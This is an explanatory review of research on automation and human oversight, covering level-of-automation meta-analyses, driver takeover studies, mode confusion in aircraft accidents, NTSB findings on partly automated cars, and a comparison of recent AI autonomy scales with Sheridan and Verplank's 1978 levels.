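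The averages are all in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but they measure how consistently an outcome changes, not how much. The correlation would be −1 whether each step up in automation reliably slowed recovery by half a second or by a minute. Onnasch and colleagues used ranks because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so readers can't calculate from these figures how much a given design would worsen performance after a failure.

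The improvement in routine performance is the best-supported result (p < 0.001). The decline in performance after a breakdown is less certain (p = 0.03), and the decline in situation awareness only just reaches the usual threshold of 0.05. Some of the evidence on awareness is also indirect, because Onnasch and colleagues counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs of low awareness. In those cases, low awareness can't be treated as an independent explanation for the errors.

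The workload result is weaker than reported. Onnasch and colleagues give a one-sided p-value of about 0.05, but their test statistic of −1.28 for 12 experiments corresponds to about 0.11. They also recorded a strong rise in workload with automation (+0.80) in Endsley and Kaber's ten-level experiment, which is hard to reconcile with Endsley and Kaber's report of lower workload when the computer selected the action. If the sign of that entry were wrong, the correct average would be about −0.38.

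### Whether choosing the action matters most

The meta-analysis is best known for its conclusion that people are much more vulnerable to a failure once the machine chooses for them. Six of the experiments compared systems that only gather and analyse information with systems that also choose or carry out an action. In these six, the average correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that choosing an action helps a person remember and understand the situation, much as people remember words better when they produce the words themselves.

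This is a reasonable explanation, but the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, with correlations of −0.82 and −1, because the other four seem to have no result for manual performance after a breakdown. Members of the meta-analysis team ran both experiments, and they looked for this pattern only after seeing the overall results. The average correlation across all nine experiments that measured manual recovery is −0.34, but without these two it is about −0.17.

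Endsley and Kaber place the harm to recovery at a slightly different point, when the person stops carrying out the actions. The two positions are hard to separate in practice because a computer that chooses an action usually also performs it. An experimenter would need to compare people who choose actions for a machine to carry out against people who carry out actions a machine has chosen, and then take the machine away from both groups.

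Designers have often used an intermediate level of automation to try to avoid the out-of-the-loop problem. Onnasch and colleagues doubted that any level gives the benefits without the drawbacks, since each increase in automation seemed to add some risk. The National Academies committee similarly found in its review that intermediate levels improve situation awareness compared with full automation, but generally not by enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem.

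Even a real trade-off wouldn't show that less automation is better. Suppose that a more automated design saves b each time it works and costs an extra c each time it fails. If p is the probability of a failure, the design is worth having when

(1 − p) × b > p × c, or p < b/(b + c)

With b = 1 and c = 200, the more automated design is better as long as it fails less than once in 201 uses. A designer needs to know both b and c to choose between the designs, and cannot get either from the rank correlations.

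### Licensed operators in plant simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning had objected that almost all of the 18 experiments tested students on simple tasks. Their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then reported a test with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, which reproduces the whole plant. Eight crews worked through test procedures for a pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. In each scenario a valve failed to close.

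If the trade-off applied to this work, crews with more automation should have had less work, known less about the plant and handled the valve worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found that automation had no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the failure. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the prediction.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) had already presented results from this and three other simulator studies. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, and the operators helped when something failed. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant, so the researchers expected them to fall out of the loop. A process expert pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have done so. The researchers identified 17 probable cases from the button presses,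 performance data, video and interviews. After experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

A simulator experiment at the French electricity company EDF partly supported the trade-off. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning note that most participants were engineers who worked alone, although their summary table lists the participants as licensed operators. The result is therefore weaker evidence about professional crews than one would conclude from the table.

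The fourth study, from 1998, raised doubts about the idea of a degree of automation. Experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation, and the researchers tried to reproduce that order from simulator records. They counted how often automatic controllers and protections acted, how long they were active and how much the operators did by hand. Almost any order was possible, depending on how the researchers combined these figures. Onnasch and colleagues used rank correlation on laboratory tasks, but that method requires an order, so it may not work for a real plant.

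### The reply and the remaining evidence

Wickens and colleagues replied that the crews' experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. Their most important objection is that the effect concerns failures of the automation, but in the experiment a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system kept working. More help from a working system could well make a plant fault easier to manage.

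The result is still relevant despite this objection. Equipment often fails while the automation around it runs as designed, and a plant designer would want to know that more automated procedures did no measurable harm in that case. The experiment did not test a procedure system that recommends a wrong step or stops working halfway through, which limits what we can conclude from it about faulty automation.

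The measure of situation awareness is also doubtful. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight process parameters were. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator may know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. A crew that was confused during the failure might also have worked out the answers by the time the questions came. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in the measure's defense that it responded to differences between scenarios in their other work, but it could do so without measuring awareness at the moment of failure.

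Eight crews is also a small sample for detecting a difference. Every scenario involved a stuck valve, so the crews probably expected a fault after the first one. They also had no competing task, which the complacency experiments suggest has a large effect. Wickens and colleagues add that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the two sides of the trade-off.

The operators' ratings did support the lumberjack effect. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty and poorer cooperation with the system at higher degrees of automation, and both effects were statistically significant. Wickens and colleagues think that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. Licensed operators may well recognise a danger that a short experiment doesn't produce. But people don't always know how they will act, as with the pilots who said they would only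 reduce an engine's power and then shut it down.

The other experiments with people who were not students are also inconclusive. Calhoun and colleagues had six people direct simulated unmanned aircraft. When the automation was unreliable, performance tended to be worse at higher levels of automation, but not significantly so (p = 0.16). Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers, who did better with an automated aid while it worked and tended to do better without it when it was unreliable (p = 0.14). Treating such nonsignificant trends as no effect makes the evidence against the trade-off look more consistent than it is.

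The laboratory evidence therefore suggests that reliable automation helps performance and, less firmly, that it harms performance when people have to take over. No one has yet shown that this harm is large, or that it is absent, for trained crews doing complex work. Even Wickens and colleagues call it an open question whether the trade-off applies to such crews. For a control room, it is sensible to treat the trade-off as a risk and test for it in that particular system, including when the automation itself fails.

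### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have collected far more data on takeovers in driving simulators, where participants are easy to find and already know the task. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself until it reaches a hazard or the limit of what it can handle, and the driver then gets a signal to take over. Researchers usually measure takeover time from that signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

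Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds across studies, but ranged from about 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 90 metres in 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were using a handheld device or doing another task that took their eyes off the road. They responded faster when the situation was more urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration and not only as a visual signal.

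Takeover time is difficult to interpret as a limit on human ability because it depends on urgency. A driver who has 20 seconds to respond may finish a sentence on a phone first, so a long takeover time may reflect a choice. Drivers also get faster with experience, so an experiment with several takeovers can make them look faster than they would be on the first, which is likely to be the only one that matters in a real emergency. Average takeover time also reveals little about the slowest drivers, and if a car gives every driver only the average time, many will not have taken over before it runs out.

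The driver's activity before a takeover matters at least as much as the car's level of automation. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier experiments, reports that situation awareness deteriorates when drivers do other tasks, both in highly automated cars and with adaptive cruise control, which only keeps a set speed and distance. Highly automated driving lets people turn to other tasks, while adaptive cruise control still requires them to watch the road. In a meta-analysis of takeovers, Weaver and DeLucia (2022) also found that other tasks made drivers perform worse.

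For cars that steer and control their speed but still need constant supervision, the evidence is less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that workload was about the same as in manual driving in some studies and at a less suitable level in others. Findings also differ on whether drivers look away from the road more often. It is therefore unsafe to assume that partial automation gives a driver spare attention for an emergency.

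### Regaining the controls and regaining understanding

A driver can have both hands on the wheel within a few seconds of a takeover request and still not know what prompted it. Takeover time measures physical readiness better than understanding. A driver who brakes may have seen a stopped lorry and decided to slow down, or may have braked by reflex without checking whether another car was close behind.

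Drivers can take over quickly and still drive poorly afterwards. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers five or seven seconds to take over before reaching an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally handled the takeover worse. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after resuming control. This is more than ten times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, though it came from one simulator. Stable steering is also only an indirect sign that a driver understands the traffic.

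Understanding the situation probably helps people take over. Separate studies by Sethumadhavan and by Clark and colleagues found that people with higher situation awareness took over faster after a problem with the automation. These are correlations, so general skill might explain both the higher awareness and the faster takeover. But they are consistent with the delay Endsley and Kiris found in people who had seen the information but understood it less well.

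The two kinds of recovery call for different help. A loud signal and controls within easy reach let a person act sooner, but neither explains the situation. To understand it, the person may need to know what the automation was trying to do, what it has already changed and what it can no longer handle. The National Academies committee pointed out that transparency helps only after the person has turned to look at the system. It expected a supervisor's awareness to be low during normal operation, and called for research into ways of rebuilding it quickly.

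Periods of manual work may help operators, but the evidence suggests that the benefits are uneven. According to the National Academies, Kaber and Endsley found in 2004 that the level of automation mainly affected situation awareness, while the time people spent in manual control mainly affected workload. An operator who regularly takes over may therefore stay skilled at the controls without gaining much understanding of what the automation was doing in between. It also matters who decides when to switch. Operators who choose the moment themselves can prepare for it, but they may be too busy to switch if they are already overloaded.

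## Accident reports and field studies: mode confusion in cockpits and inattention in cars

Laboratory experiments have not settled whether automation harms trained people doing complex work, partly because no lives are at risk in a simulator. Accident investigations and studies of working pilots and drivers provide some of the missing evidence. Most of the aviation cases below involve crews who misunderstood what was happening, while the drivers in the car crashes were usually not watching.

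### How mode confusion happens

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to its operator's inputs. An autopilot may have one mode that holds a rate of descent and another that holds an angle of descent. Mode confusion means acting on a false belief about which mode the machine is in. It typically develops in four steps:

1. Several modes share a control or a display, so the same input has a different meaning in each.
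2. The machine is not in the mode the operator has in mind. The operator may have misread the display or forgotten to change the mode, or the machine may have changed it automatically, for example on reaching a target altitude.
3. The operator makes an input that would be correct in the intended mode, and the machine carries out what it means in the actual one.
4. The feedback is too weak for the operator to notice the difference in time.

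An automation surprise is an action by an automated system that its user did not expect. Mode confusion often causes these surprises, but they at least alert the operator that something is wrong. It is more dangerous when the machine carries out an instruction the operator never meant to give and nobody notices.

### Air Inter flight 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes the investigation.

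The crew had planned to approach one runway on instruments and then circle to land on another. When the controller warned them of a delay, they chose a different approach, and the controller offered to guide them to its starting point by radar. The commission concluded, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, that the pilots then paid less attention to their position. The guidance left them out of line with the runway, so they suddenly had to correct their heading, prepare the aircraft for landing and begin the descent at the same time.

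The pilot set the descent on a panel called the flight control unit, where one window showed two different quantities depending on the mode. *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that "-3.3" meant an angle of 3.3 degrees in flight path angle mode, while "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute in vertical speed mode.

An angle corresponds to a rate of descent that depends on how fast the aircraft moves over the ground:

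rate of descent = ground speed × tan(angle)

The commission gave about 800 feet per minute as the correct rate at the normal approach speed. For a 3.3-degree descent, this implies a ground speed of about 137 knots, or 13,900 feet per minute. At that speed, the two settings compare as follows:

| | Flight path angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Display | -3.3 | -33 |
| Rate of descent | 13,900 × tan(3.3°) ≈ 800 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |
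| Angle of descent | 3.3° | About 13.4° |
| Time to descend from 5,000 feet to the height of the crash, 2,620 feet | About 3 minutes | About 43 seconds |

The exact speed makes little difference. Even at 170 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees would have required a descent of only about 1,000 feet per minute.

Some accounts treat the mode error as an established fact. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, for example, states that the crew did not notice which mode the panel was in. The commission was more careful. In the FAA's copy of its conclusions (2022), it wrote that it could not establish the reason for the high rate of descent "with any degree of certainty". It considered these explanations:

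| Explanation | The commission's judgement |
|---|---|
| The pilot forgot to change the mode, or tried to change it and failed | Quite probable |
| The pilot entered the number from the approach briefing out of habit, although it was wrong for the mode | Quite probable |
| The panel malfunctioned, through a faulty mode button or a corrupted value | Very improbable |

Only the explanation involving a forgotten or failed mode change is mode confusion in the strict sense. A pilot who knows the mode but enters the wrong number has made a slip, which a clearer mode indicator might not prevent. The commission could not determine which had happened because the A320's flight recorder stored some 200 kinds of data but omitted the targets the crew selected and some of the autopilot modes. The FAA's copy of *Facts Established by the Investigation* (2022) records the commission's finding that the aircraft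 was "almost certainly" in vertical speed mode, but the commission could not establish what mode the pilot believed it was in.

The evidence of poor monitoring is stronger. Whatever caused the descent, neither pilot corrected its rate, which was four times too high, although the instruments showed both the rate and the altitude. The captain remarked about 30 seconds into the descent that they needed to watch it, but by then the aircraft was about 1,000 feet above the ground. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61, and neither had flown this generation of aircraft before training for it. The aircraft also lacked a ground-proximity warning system, so no alarm could alert them.

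### Surveys and simulator studies of airline pilots

One accident can't show how common such confusion is. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this over several years by asking airline pilots about their experiences and observing others in simulators. They focused mainly on the flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route by giving targets to the autopilot and engines.

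| Study | Participants | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, 1992 | 135 Boeing 737 pilots | Pilots reported surprises even after gaining experience on the aircraft, often about what the system would do next |
| Simulator experiment, 1994 | 20 airline pilots | Pilots handled standard tasks well but had gaps in their understanding that appeared in unusual situations |
| Survey, 1997 | 167 Airbus A320 pilots | Surprises also occurred on a newer and more highly automated aircraft |
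| Full-flight simulation, 2000 | 18 Airbus A320 pilots | Mode errors still occurred, and pilots sometimes intervened late or not at all when the automation did something undesirable |

The surveys and simulator studies are good evidence that qualified pilots experience mode confusion, and they show what kinds occur, but they don't give a rate per flight. A pilot who has had a memorable surprise is probably more likely to return a questionnaire, and may not remember how many uneventful flights came before it. In the simulator, researchers could see what pilots missed, but they had designed the scenarios to reveal misunderstandings.

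*Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 2007) reports a later experiment in which 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a simulated trip while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the indicators of the active mode. They often failed to check a mode they had selected or to notice one that had changed automatically. Some looked at the indicator but did not work out what the new mode meant for the flight. A brighter indicator might help pilots who hadn't looked at it, but is unlikely to solve this last problem.

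The FAA formed a team to examine the wider problem after a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, killing 264 people. The pilots had been trying to land and fought an autopilot that was set to climb. The team reviewed accidents and incidents and interviewed manufacturers, airlines and pilots. In its 1996 report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, the team concluded that crews were vulnerable in managing the automation and in maintaining awareness of the situation, and it made 51 recommendations. It traced these weaknesses to design, training and regulation as well as to the pilots. Because the team drew on a broad range of sources, its conclusions are more convincing than those drawn from any single accident, although many of the sources were again reports of things that had gone wrong.

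### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed, and the readings became unreliable for about a minute at most. The autopilot disconnected, so the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude, and the aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes later.

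The disconnection also changed what the pilot's controls did. In the A330's "normal law", the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Without reliable airspeed, the computers switched to "alternate law", which lacks this protection. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and fell.

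This resembles the second step of mode confusion, but the crew did not miss the change entirely, since the other co-pilot read the message about alternate law aloud within about 20 seconds. Their main failure was in diagnosing the problem. BEA, the French accident investigation agency, concluded in its 2012 final report that the crew never identified the stall, although the stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute. *Sustained Stall* (Lacagnina, 2012) describes the possibility that they thought the warnings were false, or took the shaking of the airframe for a sign of flying too fast. If so, they would have seen a reason to do the opposite of what was needed.

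Flightglobal quotes the BEA as attributing the pilot's excessive inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". The BEA added that a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude made the problem worse. Bainbridge had predicted roughly this combination of an unpractised operator and an unusually difficult takeover.

The BEA also studied more than a dozen earlier flights in which aircraft of the same family had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. Many of those crews didn't follow the procedure either, but they all kept control. Losing reliable airspeed readings and not following the procedure therefore weren't enough to cause a crash.

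Pilots may also lose thinking skills more than manual ones. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they were out of practice. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. An airline that responded to Air France 447 only with more practice at the controls would miss some of these problems.

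### The Tempe test vehicle

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Software drove the car, and an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if it made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds in its 2019 report:

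| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The sensors detect Herzberg. The software classifies her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a collision is imminent, but its design delays any emergency response for one second |
| About 1 second | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounds an alert and starts to slow down |
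| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause.

The NTSB also criticised the company. Uber had originally put two people in each test car but removed one about five months before the crash. A camera recorded the remaining operator, but managers rarely reviewed the video. The division had no formal safety plan and had done little to counter complacency, even though its operators repeatedly drove the same routes in a car that usually handled them without help. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking whenever its own software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash and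 found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17.

The operator supervising the car had stopped watching the road, and the company's managers had stopped checking on the operator. A second person in the car might have helped, but Skitka's experiments with pairs are a reason not to assume so. A manager who had looked at the recordings would probably have seen the phone use without needing to predict the accident.

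### Recent findings on partly automated cars

Private drivers now supervise systems that are much more widely available. In a car at level 2 on SAE's driving automation scale, the driver must watch the road while the car steers and controls its speed. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) contains the most detailed official findings. It covers two crashes in February and March 2024. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 miles per hour. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away, and the crashes killed three people.

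In San Antonio, Texas, the driver had a clear view along the road for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. He was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. A camera recorded where he looked during the last five seconds:

| Direction | Successive glances | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| Road | 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds | 1.0 second |

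An earlier passage of the report gives 0.4 seconds as the total time he looked at the road, but that seems to be the length of his longest single glance. By either figure, he barely looked ahead.

Ford's monitoring system nevertheless classified him as attentive during those five seconds. It gave an alert only after a driver had looked away continuously for five seconds, and any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, with his eyes off the road 96% of the time. The San Antonio driver had looked away long enough to trigger alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and he looked away again after each one.

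Euro NCAP, a European car safety programme, sets a stricter test for its top ratings, under which a driver counts as distracted after looking away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a system meeting this test should have warned him about the accumulated glances too, though another warning might not have changed his behaviour.

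In Philadelphia, the monitoring system recorded the driver looking at the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. She was probably looking at a phone she held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another person in the same position with a phone, the camera again recorded a gaze at the windscreen. The driver had also been drinking and was travelling at about 72 miles per hour in a 45-mile-per-hour work zone.

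The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation. This is a plausible inference from the drivers' behaviour, but people also look at navigation screens, use phones and drive drunk in cars without automation, and the NTSB did not interview the San Antonio driver. Several on-road studies that the NTSB cites strengthen the inference. They found that drivers used phones and did other secondary activities more, or took longer glances away from the road, when the car was steering than when they were driving manually.

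BlueCruise also created conditions for mode confusion. Above 65 miles per hour, its adaptive cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles. Ford chose this limit to prevent the car from braking for signs and bridges that it misclassifies as obstacles. The car has separate emergency braking, but Ford did not expect it to respond reliably in conditions like these. The owner's manual did not mention the 65-mile-per-hour limit, so a driver who had seen the car slow for stopped traffic at 50 could reasonably have expected it to do the same at 75.

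Ford's research before the launch had found similar misunderstandings. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that 80% of participants in a trial of General Motors' competing system missed important cues when it disengaged. A quarter thought the car could steer itself after losing the lane markings. In Ford studies from 2019, more than half pressed the wrong buttons or wrongly believed that the system would correct any drift out of the lane. In *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, Ford told The Wall Street Journal that it had improved the displays and messages before release, and that neither customer feedback nor company research had shown confusion since. The sample sizes were not published and the tests used early or different designs, so the percentages are better evidence of the mistakes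 drivers can make than of how often BlueCruise owners make them.

Other official work on driver assistance is at an earlier stage. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has upgraded its investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system to an engineering analysis, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. The agency has been examining nine crashes and the system's response to sun glare, fog and dust. The upgrade means the agency considers a defect possible, not that it has found one. In September 2026, a member of Congress urged the agency to act on the misuse of Tesla's systems, including by drivers who fall asleep, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

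A driver can also cause a crash by overriding such a system while it is switched on, rather than by failing to supervise it. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Tesla that hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden the automation by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Because his mistake was to intervene, a camera that only checked whether he was watching the road might not have helped.

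### How much accidents can prove

Accidents are the only cases here in which mistakes had their full consequences. They show that professionals and ordinary drivers make some of the errors that experimenters produce in students. Recorders can also capture details that no witness would remember, such as a 0.2-second glance. But investigators choose cases because something went wrong, so they can usually say how many crashed drivers were inattentive but not how much inattention raises the risk of a crash, which is what a designer needs to know.

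A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose that one trip in 10 million ends in a crash and that the driver was inattentive in 90% of these crashes. The extra risk depends on how common inattention is on all trips:

| Share of all trips with an inattentive driver | Crash risk if inattentive | Crash risk if attentive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 in 10 million | 0.14 in 10 million | 21 |
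| 90% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The same accident files could therefore mean that inattention is very dangerous or that it makes no difference. Other evidence, from experiments and observations of ordinary driving, makes it very unlikely that inattention is harmless.

Accident reports also leave out most successful interventions. Almost seven weeks before the Strasbourg accident, the same Air Inter captain was descending in another A320 when its rate of descent rose unexpectedly to 5,000 feet per minute. He overrode the autopilot and levelled the aircraft at the correct altitude. Neither the airline nor the manufacturer could explain the event, which is known only because he reported it. A 2013 working group for the FAA concluded that pilots regularly deal with risks and that aviation relies on them to do so.

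Hindsight is another problem, because an investigator knows which number on which display mattered, while the crew saw it among many others. The Strasbourg commission warned that its understanding might "differ substantially" from what people understood at the time. Hindsight can also make a cause seem more certain than it is, as in the retellings that present a "quite probable" one as fact.

Crash counts for cars are incomplete as well. US manufacturers must report certain crashes that occur while a level 2 system is active or within 30 seconds of its use. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while most other manufacturers reported fewer than 32 each. Tesla's cars automatically transmit information that identifies many crashes. Ford's cars did not, and the company learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an internet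 forum. The difference in counts is therefore weak evidence of which system is safer.

Ford reports more than half a billion miles of hands-free driving and three fatal crashes in which its automation was suspected to be active, which would be about 0.6 per 100 million miles. But some of those crashes may have involved features whose miles aren't in that total, and others may be missing from the count. Hands-free driving is also possible only on selected motorways, which are safer than most roads. A fair comparison would need crash rates for similar cars on similar roads.

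The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety came closer to this in 2024. It compared Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation to the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After allowing for differences such as headlights, it found that the cars with partial automation did not have a lower crash rate. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer systems, but the comparison is a better test than counting crashes or miles alone.

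### Aviation's safety gains and the design changes

Flying became much safer while cockpits became more automated. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that a passenger's risk of death per boarding fell by a factor of about 39, from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and crew training also improved, so automation was not the only cause, and the figures don't separate the contributions. But they make it hard to argue from a few mode errors that automated cockpits made flying more dangerous overall.

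The industry also changed its designs after accidents. Airbus altered the A320's panel to show vertical speed in four digits, so that "-3300" no longer looks like "-3.3". The Strasbourg commission wanted this kind of change. In the FAA's copy of *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (2022), the commission argued for changes to the flight deck even though it had found mode confusion only "probable". A clearer display costs little compared with a crash, so it can be worth adding without proof that the old one caused the accident.

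Airliners now carry terrain warning systems that compare the aircraft's position with a map and can warn crews earlier than older ground-proximity systems. After Air France 447, airlines replaced the type of pitot tube involved, and regulators required more training in recognising and recovering from stalls. Partly in response to the 1996 report, the FAA and its European counterpart introduced certification rules that require cockpit equipment to behave predictably and help crews detect and correct errors. These measures don't depend on crews becoming more vigilant, although training still matters when an alarm sounds.

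Car safety rules are changing more slowly. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require driver monitoring that detects accumulated short glances away from the road and phones held in the line of sight. It has also asked for a requirement that cars record when partial automation is active. NHTSA had planned to consider one but dropped the proposal in 2025. Most new US cars must have stronger automatic emergency braking by September 2029. The standard requires a car to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 miles per hour and to brake at speeds up to about 90. The NTSB calculated that a car just able to meet the 62-mile-per-hour requirement, approaching at the San Antonio car's speed, would have slowed to about 39 miles per hour before impact, even if the driver never looked up. In the crash data it cites, that reduction in speed lowers the chance of serious or fatal injury from about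 76% to less than 1%.

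## AI autonomy scales and oversight rules compared with the older work

Since 2023, researchers have proposed many scales that grade AI systems by how much they do without human involvement. Comparing these scales with the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 helps to show how much they repeat the older work, as does searching their reference lists for Sheridan, Parasuraman, Endsley and Bainbridge. A missing citation does not prove that a scale's creators came up with an idea independently, because AI researchers also encounter ideas about levels through robotics and the SAE driving levels.

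### The scales side by side

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, points out that autonomy scales grade different things. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades the tasks an agent performs. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) grades the role the AI takes towards its user, as part of a larger scheme for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades the role the user takes.

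In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) use an agent's code to score several attributes separately, including how the agent consults people. They also summarise a 2021 scale by Simmler and Frischknecht. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) reuse Feng and colleagues' levels to assign agents to risk tiers.

| Scale | Levels, from least to most autonomous | Nearest levels in the 1978 table |
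|---|---|---|
| Simmler and Frischknecht | AI supports a human decision; person approves; person can veto; AI acts, then informs; AI acts independently | 2–4; 5; 6; 7; 10 |
| Morris and colleagues | AI as tool; consultant; collaborator; expert; agent | Only the top level has a clear match, at 10 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | One task; a range of tasks, with a person ready to take control; most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions; all tasks in certain circumstances; all tasks | Only the top level has a clear match, at 10 |
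| Cihon and colleagues (consultation only) | Agents always consult the user; consult about when to stop; never consult | 5 or 6; mixed; 7–10 |
| Feng and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | User as operator; collaborator; consultant; approver; observer | 2–5; mixed; mixed; 5 for some actions and 7 or above for the rest; 7 or above |

Simmler and Frischknecht's scale matches the 1978 table most closely. It puts approval, veto and notification after the fact in the same order as levels 5 to 7 of the table. The other scales match only loosely because they grade a whole job, while the table grades a single decision.

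The newer scales don't match each other well either. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for the AI, while Feng and colleagues use it for the user. A developer who describes a product as "at the consultant level" could therefore mean that the AI waits for questions or that it does most of the work and asks the user questions.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their levels from SAE's, but their level 4 resembles SAE's level 3. According to Lassiter and Bent's summary, a level 4 agent performs every task in certain circumstances, and a person provides the oversight when those circumstances don't hold. SAE level 3 also requires someone to be ready to take over, while an SAE level 4 driving feature must deal with its own failures. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 4 therefore brings back the out-of-the-loop problem that SAE's level 4 is meant to avoid.

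New scales continue to appear. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls for a single framework for AI in research to replace several overlapping ones, and adopts six levels. It says the levels describe human intervention and do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, base their levels on how much input the user gives and how much code the developer writes. They argue that people give up more control as a system becomes more autonomous. Shneiderman criticised this trade-off in the 1978 scale.

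### Citations and indirect routes

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, lists 44 references, none of them by Sheridan, Parasuraman, Endsley or Bainbridge. The edition on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website lists 46, again with none by these four researchers. Cihon and colleagues don't cite them either.

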